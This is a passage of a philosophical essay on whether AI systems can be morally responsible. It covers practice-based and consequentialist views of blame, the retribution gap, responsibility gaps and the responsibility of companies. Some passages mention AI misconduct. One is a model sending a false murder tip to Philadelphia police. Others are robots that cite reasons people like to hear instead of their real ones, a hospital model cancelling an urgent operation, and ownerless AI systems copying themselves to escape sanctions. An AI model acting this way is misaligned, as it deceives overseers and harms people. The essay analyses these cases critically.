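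Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, replies that a judgment of responsibility is supposed to match the facts. For example, someone becomes a murderer by committing murder, whether or not anyone finds out.

Champagne uses a news story from Quebec to show how much people care about this. In 2019, health officials discovered that a woman who had cared for hospital patients for twenty years was not a nurse. She lost her job, although the story mentions no harm to patients. The president of the province's order of nurses said the woman could have done something with serious consequences. Champagne concludes that people want real nurses and will likewise want to blame only what is really responsible.

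But unlike her colleagues, the woman had no degree or valid licence, and institutions award both. Being a nurse is therefore a status that a practice creates. She appeared to be a nurse but did not qualify as one under the practice's own rules. The story is a problem for Coeckelbergh, who relies so heavily on appearance, but it fits quite well with the view that practices come first.

Champagne's other example is harder to answer. Officials in China arrest a tourist for spying and ask where the tourist has hidden a secret briefcase. The tourist truthfully denies knowing, but a spy would also deny it. State television broadcasts the story, and more than a billion people blame the tourist for refusing to talk. Champagne argues that if social attitudes could make a robot responsible, then by analogy this blame would be enough for the tourist to know where the briefcase is. Since that is absurd,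 being held responsible is not the same as being responsible.

The example refutes the view that anyone is responsible if enough people blame them. But someone who puts practices first does not have to hold that view, just as someone who connects funniness with laughter can accept that people sometimes laugh by mistake. When we blame people for keeping a secret, we already excuse those who don't know it. The billion viewers would withdraw their blame if they learned the truth, so they are mistaken by their own standards. Tigard never says that blame creates the knowledge it presupposes.

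A better test is a practice that blames the wrong people without any mistake about the facts. Some states have punished a traitor's whole family. The rule required officials to punish even cousins they knew had done nothing. If practices determine who is responsible, it seems to follow that the cousins were responsible.

A defender of the practice view can reply that people can criticise one part of a practice by appealing to another. The same officials would have resented being punished for something a stranger did, and they could not easily explain why the cousins should feel differently. This is a good reply, but the criticism depends on the fact that the cousins did not commit the treason and could not have prevented it. So even within the practice, whether someone is a fitting target of blame depends partly on facts about them that the practice did not create.

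That part of Champagne's argument holds, but it doesn't show that robots fail to meet the standard. Champagne stipulates that the traveller is ignorant. He cites Himma for the claim that robots lack the mental states that blame requires, and Himma's argument depends on consciousness.

Champagne gives a separate reason to distrust what robots say about themselves. Roboticists have found that the parts of a robot that produce the explanations people trust most need not be the parts that contribute most to its performance. A robot may act on one set of principles and cite another because people like to hear it. Behdadi could point out that humans do this too. It is still a serious problem for any practice that includes machines by asking them for reasons, because the answers may contain no information about why the machine acted as it did.

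He also predicts that people will not accept AIs as responsible. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* spent a whole episode establishing whether the android Data deserves praise and blame, whereas viewers took for granted that the alien Worf does. Champagne infers that we have a deep preference for flesh. The bank robbery studies described earlier count against his prediction, since participants readily blamed the AI. However, participants had nothing at stake when they rated a character in a story, and they might behave differently if a real AI had emptied their accounts.

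Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, replies that he presented the two views as extremes only to distinguish them clearly, and that most theorists probably combine them. He takes Champagne's own remark that a person found guilty by a jury "is (and thus was) guilty" to support the idea that responsibility lies in our practices. Champagne had also said that the objective view has been around too long to be dislodged, but Tigard cites Strawson's enormous influence as evidence that it can be.

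The point about the jury is weak, because Champagne was assuming a proper method of inquiry and says in the same passage that all human judgment is fallible. Strawson's influence on philosophers is also little evidence of what the public will accept. More importantly, Tigard concedes that AI systems are not close enough to us in kind to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility as humans, and that responsibility belongs primarily to the natural moral community. He and Champagne therefore agree that nobody should blame a present-day machine as they would a person. They still disagree about whether the lesser forms of holding a machine responsible really count as holding it responsible.

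### Robots that keep the rules

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) goes further than Tigard and argues that some robots could be full members of the moral community. Gogoshin examines what people require of one another when they praise and blame, and concludes that it is much less than philosophers suppose.

Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. When the friend finds out, his resentment stings, which gives the man a new reason to keep his promises. But breaking the promise would have been just as wrong if the friend had never found out, so the resentment isn't what made it wrong. According to Gogoshin, blame influences behaviour by adding unpleasant consequences and cannot directly make anyone more responsive to moral reasons. We also seldom ask people why they did the right thing, so someone who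 helps others only to impress bystanders will usually receive the same praise as someone who cares.

Gogoshin therefore holds that a responsible agent is one that can reliably behave in accordance with moral norms. On this view, a robot that can do so is a responsible agent, whatever goes on inside it.

This seems right about praise but not about excuses. Seeing the other man's raised hands in the cafeteria changes how you feel about the shove because you learn something about his intentions. Gogoshin replies that we probe motives mainly after wrongdoing, and that what people tell us about them is unreliable and affects how we punish rather than our initial response. But resentment can fade long before anyone thinks about punishment. Anthropic's remark that Claude was probably just producing example content would also have been pointless if people cared only about behaviour.

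Gogoshin's standard also has an odd consequence for habitual wrongdoers. Gogoshin says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to comply with them. A salesman who cheats every customer would then be less responsible than one who cheats once in his career. We could avoid this by saying that the first salesman has the capacity and chooses not to use it. But then we need evidence about his abilities beyond how reliably he behaves.

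Gogoshin concedes that the robots could not feel guilt, and that blaming them might create a "blame vacuum" in which people look for a human scapegoat. One reply is that someone can be blameworthy even when others shouldn't actively blame them. A man whose wife has just died may have behaved badly at work, but that doesn't make it right for anyone to say so. Gogoshin adds that many humans, such as people struggling with addiction or severe poverty, cannot make amends either. For them, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would compensate victims and help wrongdoers or stand in for them, and suggests extending these to robots. Such institutions might well have helped the Philadelphia police. But they would work just as well if the robot bore no responsibility at all, so the need for them is no reason to count it as a member of the moral community.

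### What a participant has to be able to do

Nearly all of these accounts describe what participants can do. Behdadi says they must be able to recognise and internalise norms, react when others break them, and respond intelligibly to such reactions. Gogoshin requires reliable compliance. Strawson's exemptions presuppose abilities that exempt people lack and other people have. Stahl is the exception, but he requires nothing of the computer only because his account gives it nothing to do.

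A practice view therefore needs descriptive claims to determine who should take part, but these claims need not add up to a theory of agency. A chess club deciding whether to let a computer program enter its tournament needs to know whether the program makes legal moves in the time allowed. The organisers can find this out without deciding whether it really plays chess. In the same way, someone can find out whether a model's corrections last by giving it the same task the next day.

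The organisers also need to know the tournament's purpose. If it is to find the best human player, they will turn the program away however well it plays. The purpose of blame is more controversial. If blame is meant to get an explanation and a change in behaviour, we can list the abilities this takes and test a model for them. But many people think blame is also meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve. On that view, a machine that takes part smoothly in every exchange might still not deserve blame, because desert depends on the kind of control and understanding that theories of agency try to describe. Behdadi and Munthe recognise that excluding this view would take a normative argument against desert, not just a redefinition of terms.

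## Justifying blame and correction by their effects

Some philosophers justify blame by its effects rather than by whether the wrongdoer deserves it. Blame often makes wrongdoers behave better and discourages others from copying them, and on this view it needs no other justification. Whether to blame an AI system would then depend on whether blaming it does any good. One might hope to find that out by observation, without first deciding whether the system is an agent.

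### The lazy boy and the dog

J. J. C. Smart gave a simple version of this view in 1961. *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson 2019) quotes his example of two schoolboys who neglect their work. Tommy is so stupid that threats and promises make no difference to him. The other boy is merely lazy, and a threatening schoolmaster can make him work. For Smart, this difference is why it makes sense to hold the lazy boy responsible but not Tommy. This holds even if the lazy boy's environment completely determines whether he does his homework, because the schoolmaster is part of that environment.

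Daniel Dennett defends punishment in a similar way, as *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) explains. He argues that threats of punishment deter most people because most people are roughly rational, and that we need the threats because people don't always behave well without them. Nobody can measure how far someone made their own character, and Dennett thinks we need not try. He thinks we should hold people responsible, "within limits we take care not to examine too closely", because this produces more responsible behaviour. He also recommends taking responsibility for accidents, since people who do so are less likely to have another. The philosopher Bruce Waller replies that blaming people for things they cannot control often makes them helpless rather than more responsible.

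Critics say that this describes training, not blame. A dog may stop stealing food after a few scoldings, but that does not make it responsible for the thefts. R. Jay Wallace complains that such accounts reduce blame to rewards and punishments. These accounts also get the blamer's reasons wrong. A woman who learns that her brother has been stealing from their mother is angry about the thefts, not trying to improve him. McGeer (2014), in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, describes a deeper inconsistency. Defenders of the older view agree that only people who can reason are proper targets of blame, but they recommend steering these people with rewards and threats, as if their reasoning did not matter.

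### Blame that teaches

Manuel Vargas and McGeer also justify blame by its effects, but they think it should make people more sensitive to moral reasons, not just better behaved. A child may at first share her toys to avoid a telling-off. Later she shares them without the threat, because she notices that her friend feels left out. Vargas applies this test to the whole practice of blaming instead of to each use of it. Blaming a particular person can therefore be right even if it achieves nothing, provided that the practice makes people more sensitive to moral reasons than the alternatives would.

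McGeer explains how people could learn from blame. Someone who expresses resentment treats the other person as able to do better, and expects a reply. The reply may be an apology or an angry defence, which at least shows that the person understands they are being judged by a standard. If the exchange ends in forgiveness, both sides may understand the wrong better. Someone who takes Strawson's objective stance manages the other person without this exchange.

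Vargas has a separate account of which capacities make someone responsible, whereas Jefferson also uses the effects of blame to decide who is responsible. On her account, an agent is responsible if others can develop or maintain its moral agency by holding it responsible. She accepts some odd consequences, such as that people stop being blameworthy when they die. But she denies that whoever is easiest to influence is the most responsible, since children would then be more responsible than adults. She thinks responsibility depends instead on the ability to understand moral reasons and act on them.

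It is uncertain how well people learn from blame. Gogoshin points out that drivers may keep to the speed limit only to avoid a fine. Gogoshin also cites Hanna Pickard's work on addiction, which found that people recover better when others hold them responsible without blaming them. Jefferson accepts that we should abandon our practices where we can if they do not make people more responsive to moral reasons.

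### Desert and the retribution gap

Suppose a man confesses to a murder on his deathbed, with only a nurse to hear him. Blaming him will not improve him or deter anyone, but many people think he deserves it. Philosophers call this basic desert. Pereboom defines it as deserving blame just because one did something while understanding that it was wrong, and not because the blame would have good effects or follow from rules that people could agree on.

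Pereboom, Waller and Gregg Caruso deny that anyone deserves blame in this sense. Pereboom's cases about Plum, described earlier, are meant to show that people do not deserve blame if determinism is true. The sceptics add that chance would not make people deserve blame either, because they do not control what happens by chance. They would still protect the public and try to reform offenders. Caruso compares detaining dangerous people to quarantining the sick, which nobody thinks they deserve. If the sceptics are right, the fact that machines do not deserve blame does not set them apart from people.

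But people may go on wanting to give wrongdoers what they seem to deserve. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher predicts that robots will frustrate this desire. He cites evidence that people readily see agents behind events, punish rule-breakers even when this leaves them worse off, and match the punishment to the wrongdoer's blameworthiness. He thinks robots will cause more and more harm but lack the capacities that would make them deserve punishment. He thinks their makers will not deserve it either, because an autonomous robot acts too independently of them. People will then look for someone to punish and find no one who deserves it, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. This gap is harder to close than a gap in compensation, which an insurer can fill, because no one can deserve punishment on another's behalf.

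Danaher's claim about makers is too general. By his own standard, recklessness or gross negligence is enough to deserve punishment, and a company that ignored clear warnings from its own tests could be guilty of either. The gap exists only when the makers were careful, or careless in an ordinary way.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that people might be content to punish a robot. It describes an experiment in which a robot, Robovie, wrongly told players they had found too few objects to win a game. Afterwards, 65% of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable. Punishing robots might therefore satisfy people, but that would not show that the robots deserved it.

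Gogoshin identifies two main benefits of our responsibility practices. They encourage responsible behaviour, which prevents harm, and they get wrongdoers to make up for the harm they have done. Gogoshin argues that AI threatens neither benefit, because blame is an unreliable way to secure them and other methods can do so. The main example, taken from Waller, is Toyota, which once fired assembly-line workers for mistakes. Workers hid their mistakes as a result, and cars left the factory with several defects. The company then stopped blaming individuals, encouraged them to report problems and looked for the deeper causes, and it became known for its quality. Gogoshin adds that AI systems "can be readily reformed", and that the people with a stake in a system should decide whether to deploy it, knowing how often it fails.

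Toyota changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from dropping blame. Its managers also wanted fewer defects, whereas an AI developer may profit from releasing a system too early. Someone would have to stop such a developer, and penalties for releasing a system without consent would bring back much of what Gogoshin wants to replace. Gogoshin and Danaher could still both be right about retribution, since Danaher predicts that people will want it and Gogoshin says they should resist the urge.

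### Retraining the model and fining the developer

Suppose a language model manages appointments for a hospital. To clear a backlog, it cancels an urgent operation, and the patient becomes much sicker. The developer retrains the model until it stops cancelling urgent operations in tests. A regulator finds that the developer had hardly tested the model beforehand, and fines the company. We would naturally call the fine blame and the retraining repair, in the sense that a mechanic repairs brakes. Neither repairs the harm to the patient, who needs treatment and perhaps compensation.

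Smart's view has trouble explaining the difference. Retraining the model and fining the company both aim to prevent a repetition, and retraining may well be more reliable. If the model improves while the company treats the fine as a business expense and changes nothing, then the model resembles the lazy boy and the company resembles Tommy. Smart's view would then seem to imply that the model, not the company, is responsible.

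Smart could reply that he meant influence by threats and promises, which work because the target expects something to happen. Retraining changes the model's weights whether or not the model expects anything, much as a brain operation might cure the boy's laziness. The distinction is plausible, but it does not separate blame from a price. A tax on cancelled operations would also influence the company through its expectations, without blaming anyone.

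Vargas and McGeer can better distinguish blame from repair. On their view, the fine is blame if the company's staff learn from it what they did wrong, and can dispute it or come to see why testing matters. Ordinary retraining involves no such exchange. But correcting the model would be more like teaching a new receptionist than mending brakes if the hospital's staff explained to it why the cancellation was wrong, it applied the explanation to cases nobody mentioned, and the developer made the change permanent.

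The essay in The Gradient proposes that engineers make such teaching possible by giving robots "machine guilt", a state in which a robot represents that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and then revises how it evaluates its options. Human criticism would trigger this state, and it would not have to hurt. But a bank's fraud detector comes close to this description if it treats customers' complaints as errors, counts blocking a large payment as worse than blocking a small one, and adjusts its rules. To explain why the robot's state resembles guilt and the fraud detector's is only an error count, we would have to say what the robot understands that the detector does not.

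Whether a measure counts as blame or correction matters even if both prevent harm, because different limits apply to them. A developer may retrain a model that has done nothing wrong to make it safer, but a regulator may not fine a careful company to frighten careless ones, even if that would save lives. Jefferson faces a related problem, since her account seems to allow blaming someone who is not responsible if others would learn from it. She answers that this would be unfair, and that people would not become more moral by blaming those who cannot understand moral reasons. The second answer could be false. The first is more secure, but it does not come from the good effects of blame.

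### AI systems that nobody owns

In the hospital case, there was at least a company to fine. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and causes harm years later. They propose that the law could treat the system itself as a person for the purpose of sanctions. They regard personhood as a bundle of obligations, both to and from the person, that a society assigns to solve practical problems. A society can assign some of these obligations without the others, so an AI system might be open to sanctions without having a right to vote. They think it does not help to ask first whether the system is conscious or truly has goals.

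Leibo and colleagues model their proposal on maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize an AI system's money or shut down its software. They say such sanctions can deter other systems, satisfy people's wish for retribution, remove a faulty system, or reform it. But a system might escape by copying itself and carrying on under a new name, much as some companies do to avoid their debts. They therefore suggest that AI systems register before doing business, and that the companies running the underlying language models refuse to serve any system under sanction.

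Some of these aims require very little of the system. Seizing its money helps the victim whatever the system is like, and shutting it down protects the public. Deterrence requires more. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument that AI systems with property can be deterred because they have something to lose, but this works only if the prospect of losing it changes what they do. Seizing a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back. When an AI system has no owner, the threat has to influence the system itself, and whether it does depends on what the system is like.

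Another of their examples also relies on such facts. They ask whether an AI system trained on a dead person's records could serve as executor of that person's will. They say this depends on whether the system is faithful to the person's values, consistent, competent and hard to manipulate, not on whether it can consciously form intentions. Whether a system has these four qualities is also a descriptive question, though it is easier to test than questions about consciousness.

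### What one has to know about the target

Anyone who justifies blame by its effects therefore has to know what responds to blame, and how. Even Smart has to know that the lazy boy responds to blame differently from Tommy. This is descriptive knowledge about capacities, so critics can object that the approach needs a theory of agency after all.

Its defenders can reply that this is ordinary causal knowledge. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Similarly, a regulator doesn't need the concept of an agent to find out whether fines lead companies to test their models more. The earlier test of whether a model's corrections last doesn't require that concept either. Someone who thinks the model is an agent and someone who thinks it is a complicated thermometer could both run the test and agree on the result.

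This reply works if the aim is only to change behaviour, but an account with that aim has trouble telling blame from repair. To tell them apart, Vargas and McGeer need to know whether better behaviour comes from greater sensitivity to moral reasons. They can partly test this. If the retrained hospital model keeps operations labelled "urgent" but cancels an unlabelled one for a patient whose notes describe a burst appendix, it has probably learned to respond to the label instead of the reason. Even if the model passed many such tests, the earlier disagreement about whether a model recognises reasons at all would remain. Vargas and McGeer therefore need at least a partial account of what it takes to respond to moral reasons, though they may not need one of free will or consciousness.

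## Developers, companies and harms they did not foresee

We might do without even this partial account by blaming only humans. Nobody doubts that engineers, managers and users can respond to moral reasons. Whether or not Claude was acting as an agent when it wrote to the Philadelphia police, people had written its instructions and connected it to live websites, and they could have acted differently. The main obstacle is that machines sometimes cause harm for which none of these people seems to deserve blame.

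### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create this situation, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Together they offer three premises:

1. A person is responsible for something only if she had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does.
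3. The machine itself is not a fitting target of blame.

It follows that nobody is responsible for the harm that a learning machine does.

Matthias bases premise 1 on Fischer and Ravizza's work. He says people have control if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

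Nobody can write such a manual for a learning machine. Matthias describes an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. During a week-long conference, it learns to leave idle elevators at the conference floor, and it has to unlearn this afterwards. Because it learns by trial and error, it will make errors even if it is well built. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but it cannot predict what the elevators will do on a particular afternoon. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust.

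Premise 2 is somewhat weaker for language models. Their weights usually stay fixed during use, so a developer can test the same model its customers will get. But nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights, and the model will process web pages that nobody tested it on.

Matthias says little in defence of premise 3, but Sparrow argues for it in detail. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. He thinks the programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the aircraft learned to make choices they could not predict. He thinks the officer who sent it is not responsible if it chose its own target. The aircraft is not responsible either, he argues, because we could not punish it. Punishment, on his account,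 requires the kind of suffering that would make us feel we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, since he thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. Matthias instead thinks people will not give up learning machines, so morality and law will have to adapt.

They also argue for premise 2 differently. Matthias relies on the difficulty of prediction, and an elevator is equally hard to predict whether or not it is an agent. Sparrow relies on the claim about agency that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That is doubtful, because a woman who hires a killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer acts freely and for his own ends, and her responsibility does not reduce his.

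### Risks that developers could foresee

One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly what will happen. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open is responsible for the risk even though he can't say whom the tiger will attack. Similarly, the elevator's manufacturer could not predict that this executive would miss this meeting, but it could foresee that a system that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people. The manufacturer could have added a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes.

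In two notes on this reply, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate matter. He also says that statistical knowledge, such as that 97% of elevators work close to their optimum, does not help because it is no guarantee against errors. But duties of care rarely require a guarantee. A surgeon who knows that 3% of patients die after an operation can't tell which ones will, but she knows enough to deserve blame if she operates on someone who doesn't need it and he dies.

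In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) says that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice leads an autonomous system to cause harm is clearly blameworthy. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot does. If such a robot murdered people, he says, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it.

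This is hard to believe of a machine that learned from training, because its builders chose the training. Champagne accepts that training gives machines tendencies, so that an AI soldier will usually pick the right targets. If the builders influence these tendencies, we can blame them for creating dangerous ones, even though they do not make the machine's particular decisions.

The false tip in Philadelphia fits this pattern. Anthropic had a model carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Many web pages have forms, and people often read what others submit. It was therefore arguably foreseeable that someone would receive a false message and might take it seriously, even if nobody at the company could have predicted a false report about a murder. Whether Anthropic was careless to allow this depends on how likely and how harmful such messages were, and how easily it could have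 prevented them. We can assess these questions without deciding whether Claude is an agent.

Another reply is that an AI system is only a tool. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case presupposes something incoherent, and it does seem odd that a weapon could make its own decisions but not answer for them. If the weapon makes no real decisions, we can treat it like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place.

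Sparrow thinks the comparison with artillery fits badly with the claim that these weapons choose their own targets. He also offers the child soldier as an example of someone who makes decisions without being fully responsible for them. But even if he is wrong and the system is only a tool, a responsibility gap may remain, because tools can cause harm through nobody's fault, as when the brakes of a well-maintained car fail. Calling the system a tool implies that it can't be blamed, but doesn't show that anyone else deserves blame.

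### A gap that nobody minds

Some harms will therefore be nobody's fault, because everyone took reasonable care. The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that such gaps in responsibility are neither new nor troubling. In a passage that Champagne quotes, Demirtas compares a soldier who deploys an AI weapon with one who shoots an arrow into a war zone. If the arrow kills someone even though the soldier took all reasonable precautions, she is not responsible for the death.

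Matthias gives a similar example, in which a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost.

Champagne objects that the arrow is the wrong comparison. An arrow that kills the wrong person has gone astray, but an autonomous weapon might kill the wrong person while working as intended, because its makers intended it to choose for itself. He compares it instead to a revolver loaded with cartoon cowboys in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, and asks whether we would give such guns to the police. Presumably we would not, but if a police chief did, and a cowboy flew off and killed a bystander, we would blame the chief. The example therefore supports blaming people for their earlier choices.

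Champagne also thinks Königs contradicts himself by accepting that responsibility gaps may exist while holding that "we need not be too concerned about them". A hurricane far out at sea may bother nobody, but calling it a calamity would imply that someone suffers. Champagne thinks "responsibility gap" similarly implies that something that ought to be there is missing. If Matthias had called it the "responsibility problem", Königs could hardly have said that it exists but is not a problem.

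Whether this is right depends on the definition. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses Johannes Himmelreich's definition, by which a gap occurs when a "merely minimal agent", which can act but not bear responsibility, does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, although a normal human who did it would have been. By this definition, a fox that breaks into a securely locked henhouse and kills the hens creates a responsibility gap, but hardly anyone minds that nobody is to blame, even though the farmer regrets losing the hens. If we instead define gaps as regrettable, Champagne is right that they are all problems, but Königs can reply that there are fewer of them than people think.

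Himmelreich also defines a gap partly in terms of agency. An arrow is not even a minimal agent, so Demirtas's archer leaves no gap in this sense, while an AI weapon might. Counting the gaps that AI creates would therefore require first deciding which AI systems act.

We can better approach the dispute by asking what we lose when nobody is to blame. One loss Champagne mentions is deterrence, since developers who could always excuse themselves by pointing to a machine's autonomy would have less reason to prevent harm. But if only careful developers had this excuse, developers would have more reason to be careful. Champagne also doubts that we could tell who had been careful, since our usual evidence of a manufacturer's negligence is that its product malfunctioned. This is a real difficulty, although test records and ignored warnings are evidence too.

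Victims may also be left with no one to blame. Sparrow says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. If everyone took care, an investigation can explain what happened but cannot identify a culprit. How much this matters may depend on one's view of resentment. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the importance of such reactive attitudes is still one of the main questions in the debate, as it was in older debates about responsibility.

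### When someone else acts in between

A developer may not be responsible for even a foreseeable harm if someone else's action intervenes. In Halpern's example, the law stops treating Anne's spilled gasoline as a cause of the fire if Bob maliciously throws a cigarette into it. Sparrow and List both compare the makers of an autonomous system with parents, who are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. If a developer is like a parent, it is responsible for less than a company that makes faulty ladders, so it may benefit from calling its product an agent. List warns against letting anyone escape responsibility by saying that "the algorithm did it".

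To test whether agency makes the difference, suppose a shop sells kitchen knives, and someone uses about one in a million of them to stab another person. A factory makes knives, and about one in a million snaps and injures someone just as badly. The two harms are equally foreseeable, but most people would expect the factory to fix its knives if it could do so cheaply, while few would think the shop had done anything wrong. The natural explanation is that a stabbing, unlike a blade snapping, is someone's free act.

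But suppose a customer tells the shopkeeper that he needs a knife to kill his wife. The customer is as free as any other murderer, but we would blame the shopkeeper for selling him one. Freedom alone therefore does not explain why the shop is usually blameless. A better explanation is that the shop can't tell which customers are dangerous, so it could keep knives from them only by refusing to sell to anyone, and that it can normally rely on customers not to misuse the knives, since most obey the law and care about other people. Once the shopkeeper knows about the plan, he can easily prevent the murder and can no longer rely on the customer.

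The same explanation applies to malicious users of AI. A developer can leave some decisions to its users, who are adults and can answer for what they do. It has less excuse if it knows that fraudsters often use its model in a particular way and a cheap safeguard would stop them.

If this explanation is right, an intervening agent reduces someone else's responsibility only if that person could reasonably rely on the agent to behave. A dog acts, but an owner who knows his dog bites can't excuse himself by saying the dog chose to. Child soldiers are a harder case. Sparrow thinks we cannot easily hold commanders responsible for what child soldiers do, because the commanders do not control them. But if a commander gives rifles to ten-year-olds and they kill villagers, most of us would blame him all the more for arming people he could not control.

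This suggests that foreseeability is enough to settle most questions about developers' responsibility for present AI systems. Even if these systems are agents, few people think that we can blame them as we would blame an adult, or that developers can trust them to behave. They are more like the dog than the grown-up child, and their developers answer for risks that they could have foreseen and prevented. This would change if a future system understood moral reasons well enough for its developer to rely on it as the shop relies on its customers. We would need some account of moral agency to recognise such a system.

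### Companies as agents

Most developers are companies, so blaming the developer is not quite the same as blaming humans. According to The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), Matthias now thinks closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

Companies can create responsibility gaps without any AI. List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level, but the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks we could avoid such gaps by holding the company itself responsible.

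He first has to show that a company can act. On the account of intentional agency described earlier, it must have states that work as beliefs and goals, and be able to act on its surroundings based on them. He argues that some groups meet these conditions, on the grounds that social scientists can't explain their behaviour without supposing that they do. Economists treat firms as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations explain the Cold War as a contest between two strategic players. Pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because nobody explains anything by treating them as one. Workers on strike are not one either, since we can explain what they do by each worker's aims.

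An agent must meet three further conditions before it is fit to be held responsible. It must be able to make moral judgments about its choices and respond appropriately to them. It must have the information it needs for those judgments, or reasonable access to it. And it must control which option it takes. List thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions, for example through ethics committees and compliance departments. We can challenge such a company's decisions by giving it reasons, and it can offer reasons in return.

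List applies the same conditions to AI systems, and suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of computers. He argues that if a company can be responsible, a machine could be too, at least in principle. In both cases the people involved are still responsible for their own parts, such as designing the system, authorising its use or operating it. But he does not think their responsibility will always add up to what we would expect a single person to bear for the same harm.

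### A decision that no member supports

The discursive dilemma, a puzzle about voting, shows that a company's decisions are not simply the decisions of its members. Suppose three managers decide whether to release a medical AI system. The company's policy is to release a system if and only if it has done well enough in tests and hospital staff can catch its remaining errors.

| | Did it do well enough in tests? | Can staff catch the remaining errors? | Should the company release it? |
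|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority accepts that the system meets both requirements and still rejects the release that the policy then requires. The company can restore consistency by having the managers vote only on the first two questions and applying its policy to the results. It will then release a system that two of the three managers would have held back.

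In a more extreme case, the policy has three requirements and each of the three managers doubts a different one. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the system even though all three managers think it should not. List says that in such cases a group's judgments still depend on those of its members, but not issue by issue. Asking the managers only whether to release the system would not reveal the company's position.

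The managers may still be to blame if the system harms a patient. In the three-requirement case, every yes vote was decisive, so all three managers helped to cause the release. If they noticed that they all opposed the release but said nothing, we can blame them for their silence. We can also blame whoever designed the procedure if it was bad. But if each manager judged the evidence carefully, voted in secret and had good reason to trust the procedure, there may be very little to blame any of them for.

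A better procedure may not solve this. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, report a result by Braham and van Hees about decisions of this kind. If a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and never makes different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome, one person must be making all the decisions. A company that wants the benefits of a committee may have to accept either a responsibility gap or different people being responsible for different aspects of the outcome.

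Jiang and Naumov suggest that when no one is responsible for a harm, someone can still be responsible for that gap. Suppose two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg will kill the fish in a river. The first factory dumps its waste, and the second sees this and does the same. Jiang and Naumov count a factory as responsible for the fish's death only if it could have guaranteed their survival whatever the other did. Neither could, because the first did not know what the second would do, and the fish were already doomed when the second acted. But if the first had held back, the second could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible for killing them if it had dumped its waste. The first factory is therefore responsible for the gap.

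Most people would blame both factories, so this definition of responsibility looks too strict. The idea is still useful for companies, because we can blame managers for knowingly setting up a process in which nobody will have to answer for the results.

### Does blaming a firm bring the theory back?

Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI comes down to one of two other problems. One is the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say what each is responsible for. The other is whether a group can be responsible as a group. Which one we face depends on how we understand the agency of AI systems.

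Companies raise the same two problems. If "the company" is only shorthand for its staff, blaming it can't fill the gap left when the staff's own responsibility falls short, as in the ferry disaster. List's view can fill that gap, but it requires a theory of agency. On that theory, a machine that met the same conditions would be as responsible as the company. This way of blaming companies therefore raises the question of whether machines can be agents, which blaming only companies and their staff was supposed to avoid.

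One could distinguish companies from machines on the grounds that a company consists of people who understand moral reasons and can feel guilt. List considers a similar objection, that a company can respond to reasons only because its members can. He replies that it matters only whether the company as a whole responds to them, not how. Himma would probably reject this reply, since he thinks that only conscious beings can understand right and wrong. But he would then have to say that a company's responsibility derives from that of its members, and the ferry company's members did not seem responsible enough to account for the company's responsibility.

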